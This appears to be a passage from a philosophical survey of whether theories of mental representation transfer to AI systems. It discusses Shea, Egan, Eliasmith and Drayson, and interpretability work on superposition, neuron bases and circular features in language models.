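Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, asks instead what an AI system would need to be an agent. On many accounts, it needs internal representations of goals and some way to calculate how to achieve them. Shea argues that these are not enough, because an agent's goals must also fit together. Someone at a buffet may want both to eat a lot and to keep the respect of friends. That person can make progress on both goals by weighing them in a fairly stable way, but will keep undoing that progress if their priorities change every minute.

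Suppose a travel program has booked a $300 flight, and a flight three hours shorter costs $400. Any change costs $20. One part of the program values an hour at $50, so it pays $120 to save time worth $150. Another part values an hour at $10, so it switches back, recovering $80 after the fee and losing time worth $30. The traveller now has the original flight and is $40 poorer, and the program can repeat the cycle. The program can represent every price and departure time correctly and still fail to act as a single agent.

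Many philosophers who regard representations as real internal states identify them one at a time, which doesn't guarantee that the representations will cohere. In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, Shea (2025) therefore adds coherence as a dimension of agency, separate from the sophistication of the system's planning. The need for coherence grows as planning becomes more complex, because the system has more ways to defeat its own purposes. People are often incoherent too, so the requirement is a matter of degree. Shea compares it to an assumption biologists make when they explain an organism's evolved traits as if a rational agent had chosen them.

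An artificial system could meet this condition. The travel program would need a single value for an hour, or some procedure that kept its two values consistent, and neither requires living cells. Shea expects that engineers who want to build agents will supply such mechanisms through design or training.

The argument also implies only that an agent's representations must hang together to some extent, not that a system without unity of purpose has no representations. Sprevak and Fallon take it to suggest that philosophers should perhaps ascribe an agent's representations all together instead of one by one. In that case, what the Paris state represents in an artificial agent might depend on how it fits with the agent's other states. This would make content harder to identify in agents, but simpler systems could still have it.

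Some current systems may be agents of a modest kind. As Millière and Buckner report, Butlin proposed in 2025 that an agent is a system that can learn to choose outputs because they help it reach a goal over several steps. Many language models fine-tuned on human preferences, or equipped with memory and tools, arguably qualify. Butlin sets a higher standard for desires, which require a system to reason with its goals and to acquire an integrated set of them through learning. Most such systems probably fall short of this standard because designers specify their goals.

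### Content without a mind

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models have contents of their own, but they deny that this gives the models a mind, an understanding of language or consciousness. They say that states with content may be an important step toward understanding and agency but are unlikely to be enough. Someone can therefore accept that a chatbot's Paris state represents the city and still agree with Searle that the chatbot understands nothing.

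Goldstein and Levinstein likewise look for more than representations before they ascribe beliefs and desires to a system, which must also have the right dispositions to act. Millière and Buckner describe the main difficulty as instability, because a model may answer the same question differently when a user rephrases it. A state could represent the Louvre as being in Paris each time it is active without being a settled belief.

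Another possible addition is a higher-order representation, a representation of one of the system's own representations. Megan Peters and Hojjat Azimi Asrari think brains have such states when they estimate how likely a perceptual judgement is to be right. According to Sprevak and Fallon, Butlin's 2026 paper considers whether similar states could explain why language models can sometimes describe and predict their own behaviour. Butlin finds initial evidence for such states in language models, but does not regard it as conclusive.

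The evidence is hard to interpret because a network's later states all depend on earlier ones. Suppose a model outputs "I'm not sure when the Louvre opened." It might have a state about how weak its own information is, or just a state about how obscure the question is. Eliasmith's rule against causes inside the system's own computation would exclude the first reading whatever the evidence.

Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, start from the idea that people are aware of being in their conscious states, and explain this awareness by a further, higher-order mental state about the first. If this explanation is right, finding suitable higher-order states in a language model would be some evidence of consciousness. On other theories, it might show only that the model tracks its own processing.

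Whether a being has moral status, meaning that its interests matter for their own sake, is a further question. Many philosophers connect moral status with the capacity to feel. A thermostat might represent a room as cold, but that gives nobody a reason to act for the thermostat's sake.

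## The view that content is an explanatory description

In most of the theories so far, a state gets its content from a statistical, historical or structural relation. The philosopher Frances Egan argues in *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014) that no such relation is likely to pick out a single content, even in a brain, and that scientists choose among the candidate contents based on what they want to explain.

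Egan starts with a device that adds. A device computes addition if we can pair its physical states with numbers so that, for example, going into the states for 2 and 3 causes it to go into the state for 5. This description doesn't specify what the numbers count or measure. Egan calls the numbers the device's mathematical content. Contents that belong to a particular task, such as edges for vision or joint angles for reaching, are cognitive contents.

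### One filter in an eye and an ear

Egan's main example is a filter that the vision scientist David Marr described in 1982. The filter takes the brightness at each point of the retinal image, smooths out small fluctuations and measures how the rate of change varies across the image. Its output switches between positive and negative where the brightness changes sharply.

A simple version for a single row of inputs is

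yᵢ = ¼xᵢ₋₂ − ½xᵢ + ¼xᵢ₊₂

This formula first replaces each input with a weighted average of itself and its two neighbours, with weights of ½, ¼ and ¼. Then, for each place in the row, it adds up how far the averages on either side exceed the average there. If the inputs are 10, 10, 10, 10, 30, 30, 30 and 30, and the row continues unchanged at both ends, the outputs are 0, 0, 5, 5, −5, −5, 0 and 0. The sign changes between the fourth and fifth places, where the input jumps.

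In an eye, the inputs could be the brightness at eight neighbouring points, and the change of sign could mark the edge of a table. In an ear, they could be the loudness at eight successive moments, and the change of sign could mark the start of a note. Egan thinks each of the senses may well contain a device like Marr's. A program in a phone could also compute the formula, which describes all these devices equally well.

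To explain how the filter helps anyone to see, we need both the formula and the fact that sharp changes in brightness usually occur at physical boundaries, such as the edges of objects. Egan includes such facts about the environment in the "theory proper", along with the function and the steps that compute it. Together they are enough to explain why the device succeeds or fails. Saying that the output "represents an edge" adds what Egan calls a gloss. The gloss connects the mathematics with the ability we wanted to explain, which is seeing what is where, without describing any further mechanism.

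The linguist Noam Chomsky goes further and treats descriptions of what such states represent as loose talk with no place in the science of the mind. Egan replies that without the gloss, nobody could tell that a theory about smoothing and rates of change was a theory of vision.

The gloss also allows for error. A shadow across a table can produce the same eight brightness values as the table's edge, so the filter gives the same outputs for both. The filter has misrepresented the shadow as an edge if its task is to find the edges of objects, but it has made no mistake if its task is to find changes in illumination. A fault that made it output 7 instead of 5 would be a mathematical error, whatever the task.

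Egan illustrates how content depends on the setting by imagining a planet where light behaves differently. A visual device there is physically identical to one on Earth but responds to shadows instead of edges, which still helps its owner see what is nearby. A scientist there would say that its states represent shadows. A textbook for both planets could say that the device represents "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows. In Egan's story, few people buy the book because readers want to know how they see their own surroundings. On Earth, "edge" is a more useful description than "edgedow", though not a more correct one.

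### What transfers and what depends on our interests

On this view, the mathematical part of a theory applies to any device that computes the same function. Egan says it covers "both biological and artifactual computers". The goldfish's integrator cells and the iCub's network both keep a running total of movement commands, so they can share mathematical content. The cognitive content does not carry over automatically, because someone has to relate each total to an ability, such as holding the eyes still or keeping track of where the head points.

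Egan's view also changes the dispute about the iCub's errors, because it implies that no single measure of them is correct for every explanation. We should measure them against the head's angle if we want to explain how the robot keeps track of its head, and against the total of the commands if we want to explain how well the circuit adds them up.

The same is true of brains. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan returns to the frog that snaps at flies. A biologist who studies how the frog lives in its environment will probably say that the frog's brain state represents a fly. Someone who studies how the frog's visual system works may prefer to say that it represents a small dark moving thing. Egan doubts that anyone can settle what the state represents without saying which explanation they want.

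Researchers still aren't free to assign whatever content they like. A system's states could represent share prices only if they tracked share prices, which would require a causal connection with the market. The system must also use the states in a way that contributes to the ability in question. So Egan keeps much of what the other theories require, but denies that it is enough to determine content.

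The mathematical part transfers easily to an artificial system only once someone has found the function it computes. Engineers can list every multiplication a language model performs, but Egan wants a description in terms of functions that scientists already understand, such as vector subtraction. Researchers don't have such descriptions for most of what language models do. More than one function may also fit the same activity, as with eye position and its square.

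A more general difficulty is that explanatory interests are themselves states with content. Grice's account of the bus bell had the same problem when applied to neurons. Egan can avoid the problem by applying the theory only to parts of the brain and leaving people's thoughts still to be explained. But according to Mace and Roskies's *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Egan's 2025 book also takes a deflationary view of perception and of everyday talk about thoughts. A scientist's interest in vision would then be about vision only relative to somebody's interests, and it is hard to see where this regress would stop.

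### Whether vehicles are also up to us

Egan treats content as partly a matter of choice but regards vehicles as real physical structures. Eliasmith, however, conceded that higher-order vehicles are "in some sense, up to us", because researchers decide which neurons to group together.

Mace and Roskies use a similar point against Egan. To find a vehicle in the brain, experimenters look for a signal that correlates with something they have chosen to study, such as a feature of a stimulus. They provisionally treat the signal as representing it, and then revise their account of both the vehicle and its content. They may decide that the vehicle is the timing of spikes instead of the firing rate, or a whole population instead of one cell. Mace and Roskies conclude that content cannot be a mere gloss on the theory if scientists need it to identify the vehicles.

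Egan accepts that content can serve as a placeholder while a theory is incomplete, and can guide the search for a mechanism. The disagreement is about whether these roles make content part of the theory. Even if researchers need to assume a content to find a mechanism, it doesn't follow that the mechanism depends on that assumption. But if two assumptions about content led researchers to group the same neurons differently, and both groupings explained the animal's behaviour equally well, then which neural states count as vehicles would depend on researchers' choices, as content does.

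Eliasmith answered that a higher-order vehicle is more likely to be real when several kinds of reason support the same grouping. The eye-position cells meet this standard well, because their firing, their inputs and the effects of silencing or exciting them all support grouping them together. This agreement would be a strange coincidence if researchers had merely imposed the grouping. However, the same evidence fits both "the eyes are here" and "keep the eyes here". The agreement therefore supports the vehicle better than it supports any particular content, which is roughly the combination Egan defends.

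### Observed entities or theoretical posits

In *Neural Representations Observed*, the realists Thomson and Piccinini (2018) argue that neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate representations, and that representations are therefore as real as neurons. Their examples include retinal cells that respond to movement in one direction, cells in the motor cortex that fire before the hand moves a particular way, and cells in the prefrontal cortex that keep firing after a stimulus has gone.

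Thomson and Piccinini also apply the data-processing inequality to memory. Suppose a monkey sees a light on the left or the right, each equally often, waits in the dark and then chooses the correct side, with 90% accuracy for each side. Its choices carry about 0.53 bits of information about the light. If the choices depend on the light only through the monkey's internal state during the wait, that state must carry at least 0.53 bits too. Thomson and Piccinini remark that anyone who doubts that the behaviour depends on an internal state could test this by removing the animal's brain.

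This is a good argument that the information is somewhere in the monkey. It would apply equally to a robot that did the same task, but it doesn't establish what the state means in either case.

Thomson and Piccinini want to show that neural representations are no longer theoretical posits, which are things scientists have reason to believe in because a successful theory implies that they exist. Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, objects that nobody has observed representations in the sense this argument requires. Much of the evidence for maps in the human brain comes from scans that measure oxygen in the blood. Researchers have to infer neural activity from the oxygen, compare scans from different tasks and average the results. Drayson compares this to detecting rain by looking at puddles.

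An electrode in a single neuron measures its activity more directly, and Drayson allows that this may count as observing neural activity. But it doesn't count as observing a representation. By Thomson and Piccinini's own criteria, a representation must have both content and a suitable role in the system, and an experimenter needs a theory to judge whether a voltage has them.

The argument from manipulation draws on the philosopher Ian Hacking's view that if we can directly affect what we observe by manipulating something, we have reason to think it is real. Bence Nanay used this idea in 2022 to defend realism about mental representations without endorsing any particular theory of them. Drayson replies that these manipulations also depend on theory.

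Drayson discusses brains, but artificial networks make the objection more convincing. Engineers can read every activation in a network exactly and change any of them. If observation and manipulation were enough to establish that a system has representations, this should be easier to do for artificial networks than for brains. Yet people who agree about all the activations still disagree about whether any of them has content.

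Theoretical posits can be real, and Drayson's conclusion leaves neural representations as well supported as the theories that include them. The question for artificial systems is then whether the best explanations of what they do also need representations, and whether these would be representations in the same sense as neural ones.

### One word in several sciences

Scientists are often unsure how to apply the word "representation". A commentary on *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023) summarises four experiments in which Luis Favela and Edouard Machery gave neuroscientists and psychologists short descriptions of brain activity. The participants were generally not confident about whether to call the activity a representation.

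According to Sprevak and Fallon, the philosophers Nina Poth and Annika Schuster hold that the concept of representation used in AI differs fundamentally from those used in cognitive science and scientific modelling, in content, use and the ability to misrepresent. PhilEvents lists their June 2026 talk as "Mental, Scientific, and Artificial Representations". By contrast, Poldrack's *The physics of representation* (2020) holds that states of both biological and artificial networks qualify as representations in the sense philosophers use.

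These positions may be more compatible than they look. A claim about the concept that AI researchers use doesn't establish which states their systems have. Engineers might call every activation a representation even if only some activations met a neuroscientist's or philosopher's stricter definition.

Ben Baker and colleagues, in *Use and usability*, explain why definitions of representation differ even within a field. The loosest definition, common in machine learning, only requires a state to carry information. A stricter one requires the information to be useful for the system's goals, or in a format the system could easily use, or both. Neuroscientists often test for this with a linear decoder. The strictest definition, which many philosophers prefer, requires the system to actually use the state.

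A state can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. The signals leaving the retina carry useful information about which object is in view, but the brain has to process them further before a simple decoder could extract it. A rat in a maze may have information about the texture of the walls that is easy to decode but doesn't help it find food. Another state may carry information that is useful and easy to decode but have no effect on what the rat does.

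Baker and colleagues also held an informal poll at a 2024 conference on computational neuroscience. Visitors to their poster marked which definition they used when thinking about representations and which they used in their publications. The answers varied widely, but nobody reported using a stricter definition in print than in thought. The group was small and self-selected, but the result suggests that some researchers believe more about representations than their published evidence supports.

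Some researchers think the ambiguity is useful. Favela and Machery's *Precis* of their study mentions the possibility that an imprecise concept lasts because people in several disciplines can use it. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, defend the ambiguity for another reason. Neuroscientists use the concept to help explain abilities such as vision and memory, but they don't yet know what form a successful explanation will take. It may involve single neurons, whole networks or processes that unfold over time, so a precise definition now could rule out the right explanation.

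The purpose of the concept still limits its use. When people press on their closed eyes, they see spots of light because cells in the retina respond to pressure. Scientists say these cells represent light, not pressure, because only the response to light contributes to vision. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa also reject uses of the word that serve only to win professional attention.

Their defence works better for a research programme than for an argument about transfer. A neuroscientist can leave the definition open while looking for a mechanism, but someone who concludes that a robot represents things just as a fish does must use "represents" in the same sense for both.

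### When a disagreement is only verbal

Suppose an engineer says that an image network represents a picture's background, because a decoder can recover the background from the network's activations. A philosopher denies this, because the network never uses that information. If they agree about how well the decoder works and what the network does with the activations, they disagree only about what "representation" means. If each defined the word, they could accept each other's claims. Baker and colleagues think many disputes between fields are of this kind.

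A difference between two systems is more than verbal if it remains when we apply one definition to both. If a representation of gaze direction must help to control the gaze, the fish's cells qualify and the iCub's estimate does not, because the estimate did not yet steer the robot's gaze. On Egan's view, a theory could likewise fail to transfer because the machine computes a different function, or because the function doesn't help with any task in the machine's surroundings.

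Changing definitions mid-argument can also lead to a false conclusion. For example, someone might show that a language model's activations carry information about Paris, call them representations of Paris, and then conclude that the model can be wrong about the city. The evidence supports only the loose, engineering sense of "representation", but the conclusion depends on the stricter, philosophical sense. Landau and Keren consider it legitimate to move from the first sense to the second, as long as whoever does so explains what determines the content.

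People who use the same definitions and accept the same measurements can still disagree about whether a system can be wrong about the world when nobody is trying to explain what it does. Suppose a chatbot writes that Montreal is farther north than Paris, which is false but which most of its judges believed. On a historical theory, the chatbot's training could settle whether the states behind the answer misrepresent the cities or correctly represent what people believe. For Egan, that question has no answer until someone says which of the chatbot's abilities they want to explain. No experiment on the chatbot would decide between these two views.

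## Which parts of an artificial network carry content

A historical theorist and a follower of Egan can argue about what the states behind a chatbot's answer represent without identifying those states. In the goldfish, the candidates are fairly clear because Eliasmith takes single neurons as the basic vehicles of content and builds higher-order vehicles from them. A language model on an ordinary computer has no cells, and several different things could serve as its basic vehicles.

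### Transistors, numbers and artificial neurons

The most literal counterpart of a neuron is a transistor, an electrical switch on a chip. But the same transistors multiply numbers for one layer of a network, then for the next, and a moment later perhaps for a different user. As a result, the state of any one transistor, taken across all conditions, carries almost no information about dogs or Paris. The computer can also move an activation to another part of its memory without changing the model's answers.

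A stored number is a better candidate for carrying content. In the simplest format, a computer stores 0.75 as two binary digits, 1 and 1, which are worth ½ and ¼. The number is a weighted sum of the states of two memory cells, 1 × ½ + 1 × ¼, just as eye position is a weighted sum of firing rates. (Most language models use a format that also scales the digits by a power of two, so the sum is slightly more complicated.) The computer itself applies the decoder, because its circuits for adding and multiplying treat the first digit as worth twice the second.

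An artificial neuron is even more abstract, since it is a rule for multiplying inputs by weights, adding the results and applying a function to the sum. In the brain, only the higher-order vehicles are "virtual" in Eliasmith's sense. If the artificial neuron is the smallest functional unit of the network, then even the network's basic vehicle is virtual, because it is a description of what the hardware does.

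This difference probably doesn't matter much for content. Engineers designed the hardware to combine the digits in one particular way, and every later calculation depends on their being combined that way, so we have much less choice about how to group digits into activations than about how to group cells into a dog detector.

The weights may also carry content, and Mallory distinguishes the contents stored in them from the contents of activations. Eliasmith's rule doesn't easily apply to weights, because a trained model's weights stay the same for every input, and a quantity that never varies carries no mutual information about anything. The weights depend on the world only in that different facts would have led to different training.

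### Features as directions

Researchers who study the insides of networks usually look for features. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that "feature" sometimes refers to a vehicle, such as a neuron, and sometimes to a content, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. It is clearer to use "feature" for the property represented and "vehicle" for the neuron or direction that represents it.

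According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature corresponds to a direction among a layer's activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, express this as a sum:

a = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …

Here a is the list of activations, xⱼ is the strength of feature j, and wⱼ is the list of numbers that gives that feature's direction. The network may need many nonlinear steps to detect a dog. The hypothesis is only that it then adds the result to the activations linearly.

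Suppose a layer has two units, and that the direction for "dog" is (1, 0) and the direction for "indoors" is (0.6, 0.8). A dog indoors, with both features at strength 1, gives the activations (1.6, 0.8). The first unit's activation is higher than the strength of "dog" because "indoors" also adds to it. To recover the strength of "dog", we need the weights 1 and −0.75, which give 1.6 − 0.6 = 1. So the direction that adds "dog" to the activations differs from the direction that reads it back. They are the same only when the features' directions are at right angles.

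In Eliasmith's account of the brain, the weights only read out content, and the encoding can be nonlinear but the decoding is linear. The hypothesis about artificial networks instead makes the encoding linear and allows the decoding to be nonlinear.

The success of a linear decoder therefore doesn't prove the hypothesis. In the earlier eye-position example, one unit is active only when the eye is right of centre, and another only when it is left of centre. Subtracting the second unit's activation from the first's gives the exact position. But the activations are (0.5, 0) when the eye is at 0.5 and (0, 0.5) when it is at −0.5, so they don't move along a single direction as the eye moves.

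For each token, most language models keep a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds its results to those numbers. Some of these layers, the multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), contain the artificial neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that each such neuron adds one fixed list of numbers multiplied by its activation. Each fixed list is a direction, so the stream literally contains a weighted sum of directions. Under the hypothesis, some set of directions also matches features people can understand.

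A single number in the stream is a poor candidate for a vehicle. As Elhage and colleagues observe about similar lists, we could mix the numbers and adjust the later weights to undo the mixing. Each number would then respond to different things, but the model would behave exactly as before. Mixing MLP neurons can't generally be undone this way, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately.

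### Three features in two dimensions

A layer with two units can represent at most two features in directions at right angles to each other. A layer that represents more features than it has dimensions is in superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions. Red is (1, 0), green is (−½, √3/2) and blue is (−½, −√3/2), so the three directions are 120° apart.

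To read a colour, we multiply the activations by the numbers in that colour's direction and add the products:

| Active colours | Red reading | Green reading | Blue reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Red and green | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Red, green and blue | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Many networks set negative values to zero. With that step, red alone correctly gives 1, 0 and 0. Red and green together give 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which are the right colours at half strength. All three colours together give the same result as no colour.

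Interference can also hide a weak feature behind a strong one. If red has strength 1 and green has strength 0.4, the reading for green is 0.4 − 0.5, or −0.1, which the network sets to zero. A more complex decoder could detect the green, because each point in the plane corresponds to only one mixture of at most two of these colours. But no decoder can identify the mixture when all three are present. For example, a dark red of strength ⅓ and a salmon pink with red at 1 and the other two at ⅔ both give the activations (⅓, 0).

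Interference can therefore cause misrepresentation, which a theory of content has to explain. If salmon is rare, the state depends mostly on dark red across all conditions, so on Eliasmith's account it misrepresents a salmon patch as dark red.

Superposition does little harm when features are sparse, which means that few of them are active at once. A large layer also has more room. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite a lower limit on how much some pair of directions must overlap, on a scale from 0 for a right angle to 1 for the same line:

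overlap ≥ √((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

for n features in d dimensions. For three features in two dimensions the limit is ½, which the colours meet exactly. For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions it is only about 0.015. But the room is easy to exaggerate. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* repeats a claim that 100 dimensions could hold 100,000 directions, all within two degrees of a right angle to one another. The formula rules this out, since some pair would have to overlap by about 0.1, which is nearly six degrees from a right angle.

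Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, when the directions are spread as evenly as possible, a reading of this kind identifies every set of active features no larger than roughly the square root of the number of dimensions. It can also identify most random sets that are considerably larger. Storing features is also easier than computing them. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), for certain families of on-off tasks, a network that computes every task needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers. If content requires use, a layer may represent fewer features than it could store.

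### From neurons to directions and back

Superposition became popular because it explained why some neurons respond to unrelated things. In the image network Inception v1, for example, one neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The AI company Anthropic (2023) concluded from such cases that the neuron is not a natural unit for understanding a network.

Elhage and colleagues had already shown that superposition can arise in training. They trained small networks to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four of them as two opposite pairs. When each was absent 90% of the time, they stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. The researchers warned that it was very unclear how far this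 applied to real networks.

Researchers looked for such directions in language models by training sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In 2024, they found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* reports that when researchers amplified this direction, the model answered a question about the most calorific food at McDonald's with "The Golden Gate Bridge itself." This is good evidence that a direction can act as a unit.

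A direction in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary can look meaningful even if the network has learned nothing, so looking meaningful is not enough to show that the direction carries content. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders and similar tools can give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans seemed to find responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.

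The dictionary's size also affects what it contains. A small one might have a single direction for dogs, and a larger one separate directions for spaniels and poodles. Williams and colleagues say that researchers lack a principled way to choose between such decompositions, and doubt that there has to be a single true one. This is not much of a problem for a theory of content, because a state can represent something as both a dog and a spaniel. A more serious problem is that "cat" and "car" describe a set of activations no better, mathematically, than "cat plus car" and "cat minus car". Later processing can help decide between these descriptions. If a later neuron responds to cats whether or not a car is present, that favours "cat" and "car".

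In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a language model's computation as sparse autoencoder directions do.

That October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went further and rejected superposition as the explanation for the puzzling neurons in Inception v1. Cammarata had helped find the best-known example, in which the network seemed to store a car feature across a set of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network uses that combination. If so, it would fail Eliasmith's requirement of use and would not count as a vehicle for "car", even if a researcher could accurately decode cars from it.

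Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with one main job on each side has two poles that both count toward the 90%. Another 7% or so of poles have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it studied an older model with weaker tools.

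Many odd combinations can be explained by how the neuron developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so whether it has one job or several depends on how weak an activation we count. Neuroscientists face the same question. The human neuron famous for responding to pictures of Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

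Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few selected groups of neurons called experts. They set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero on every token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Another model used these descriptions to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text.

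The state behind a single prediction may involve a great many neurons, even if nearly every neuron has one main function. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

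### One neuron, two causes and one effect

The answer also depends on whether we look at what activates a neuron or what the neuron does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that responds both to John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and to the evangelist John. These have nothing to do with each other, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely.

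To find such effects, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as a way to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The J-lens averages, over many tokens, how small changes at one layer affect what comes later. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

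If causes determine content, the neuron seems to mean "this hacking tool or this evangelist". On Millikan's theory, which starts from how the rest of the system uses a signal, it more plausibly means that the next word is "John". Eliasmith's theory considers both a vehicle's causes and its effects, so it doesn't clearly favour either reading. The dispute over whether neurons are "clean" is therefore partly about which theory of content is right.

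Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. These results count against the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily, but they don't show that each neuron is the vehicle for a whole concept.

They also don't rule out directions as vehicles of content. Each MLP neuron adds its own fixed direction to the residual stream, and later layers receive only the sum. Several hundred neurons with related functions could together produce a direction that represents Paris, much as the fish's 40 cells together represent eye position. The single neuron and the combined direction could then both be vehicles, with different contents.

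### Circles and spokes

Some features, such as the day of the week, don't fit on a line. The days repeat in a cycle, so Sunday should be as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that language models represent the days in a circle, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle for arithmetic. If the days are evenly spaced, each is about 51° from the next, so adding four days to Saturday means moving about 206° around the circle to Wednesday.

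This refutes the claim that every feature has its own single direction. It is still consistent with the broader idea that activations are sums of directions, because a circle lies in a plane and any point in a plane is a sum of two directions.

The 2024 paper also suggested that the circle represents time continuously, so that a point between two days might stand for an hour. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an early layer's activations around the circle in equal steps, the model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly between days. This suggests seven separate states arranged in a ring.

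They then gave the model sentences that combined a day with one of 22 clock times. Early hours moved the activations slightly toward the previous day and late hours toward the next. These shifts never exceeded 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

They also asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation for "Wednesday" halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted time by about a minute at most. Moving it the same distance along another direction, which separated late hours from early ones, changed the predicted time by one to two hours. The model represents the time of day, but apparently not on the circle.

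When sentences expressed uncertainty between two days, the activations mostly stayed in line with one of the days and moved toward the centre of the circle. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the circle's radius. This counts against the alternative reading that a point between Monday and Tuesday means "Monday or Tuesday".

The evidence has limits. Part of the step-like pattern comes from the words for the days in the model's output, and changes near the last layer produced smoother effects. Days of the week are also discrete, so a continuous feature such as colour might behave differently. Gupta and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Feucht and colleagues, which found that a model can arrange a cycle in a circle without using the circle for its calculations.

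Structural theories of content have to take this result into account. A researcher can draw a smooth curve through seven points, one for each day, and every other point on the curve then has a precise position between two days. But the curve doesn't show that those positions have any content in the network. The match between the circle and the week seems to justify attributing content only to the states that the network enters and uses.

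### Several kinds of vehicle

Mallory argues that artificial networks, like brains and natural languages, may have several kinds of vehicle and several formats, so perhaps we should not expect one answer. In a language model, directions in activation space carry some contents, and distances between activations carry others.

The same distance between activations could be a vehicle in one network and not in another, depending on the network's design. Most language models have attention layers, which compare the current token with earlier ones. The model derives lists of numbers from the tokens, multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the products to get a score, which depends on the relation between two activations and not on either alone. It then copies more information from the tokens with higher scores. Older recurrent networks compress everything they have read into a single list,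 and Mallory points out that they have no operation for comparing tokens in this way.

Other vehicles have no useful relations to one another. A model's developers may give "dog" and "cat" different numbers in the list of tokens, but the order of the numbers usually means nothing. Mallory calls such representations nominal.

Colin Klein argues in a 2026 paper, as Sprevak and Fallon summarise it, that current language models can represent complex structures, such as causes and grammar, but in formats that are remarkably simple compared with ours. In a format that only adds directions together, for example, the directions for "dog", "bites" and "man" have the same sum in any order, so the sum cannot distinguish a dog that bites a man from a man who bites a dog. A network can get round this by using separate directions for the biter and the bitten, much as Spaun combines each number with its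 place in the list. A network with a simple format can therefore still represent complex content, but it has to keep track of the structure in some other way.

Some researchers doubt that single neurons are the right place to start even in brains. According to Sprevak and Fallon, Daniel Burnston and Tomás Ryan think the debate about neural representation wrongly assumes that single neurons encode information in their spikes and that this is fundamental. On their view, anyone who speaks of neural representation is instead committed to "latent structures" that govern how the whole organism behaves and could take many physical forms.

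If Burnston and Ryan are right, finding an exact software counterpart of the neuron matters less than it seemed, because the neuron, Eliasmith's basic vehicle, isn't basic for content in the brain either. A drawback of their proposal is that researchers can't use a structure known only from an animal's overall behaviour to identify which internal state was wrong when the animal makes a mistake.

### Whether content needs linearity

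A theory of content needs vehicles whose states vary with the world and affect later processing. The same vehicle must also be identifiable on different occasions, or there would be no standard by which its state on one occasion could be wrong. A neuron, a direction, a position on a circle or an attention score can meet these conditions, which do not require linearity.

Linear features are quick to access because, as Elhage and colleagues explain, a neuron in the next layer can pick one out in a single step. This is also the reason to prefer linear decoders in Eliasmith's model of the brain.

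Suppose two units each take the value 1 or −1, and the network's task depends on whether they agree. Their product gives the answer, but computing it takes a further layer with nonlinear units. If content includes only what the next step can use directly, the agreement is represented in the second layer but not the first. On a historical theory, the first layer could already represent the agreement if training kept that pair of units because their agreement helped the network succeed.

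## Tests that separate a representation from a readable signal

A researcher who trains a nonlinear probe on that first layer can find out whether the two units agree, even if no later part of the network computes this. The probe's success shows that the information is in the layer but not that the network uses it, just as an electrode wouldn't show that an animal uses Eliasmith's "blue" state.

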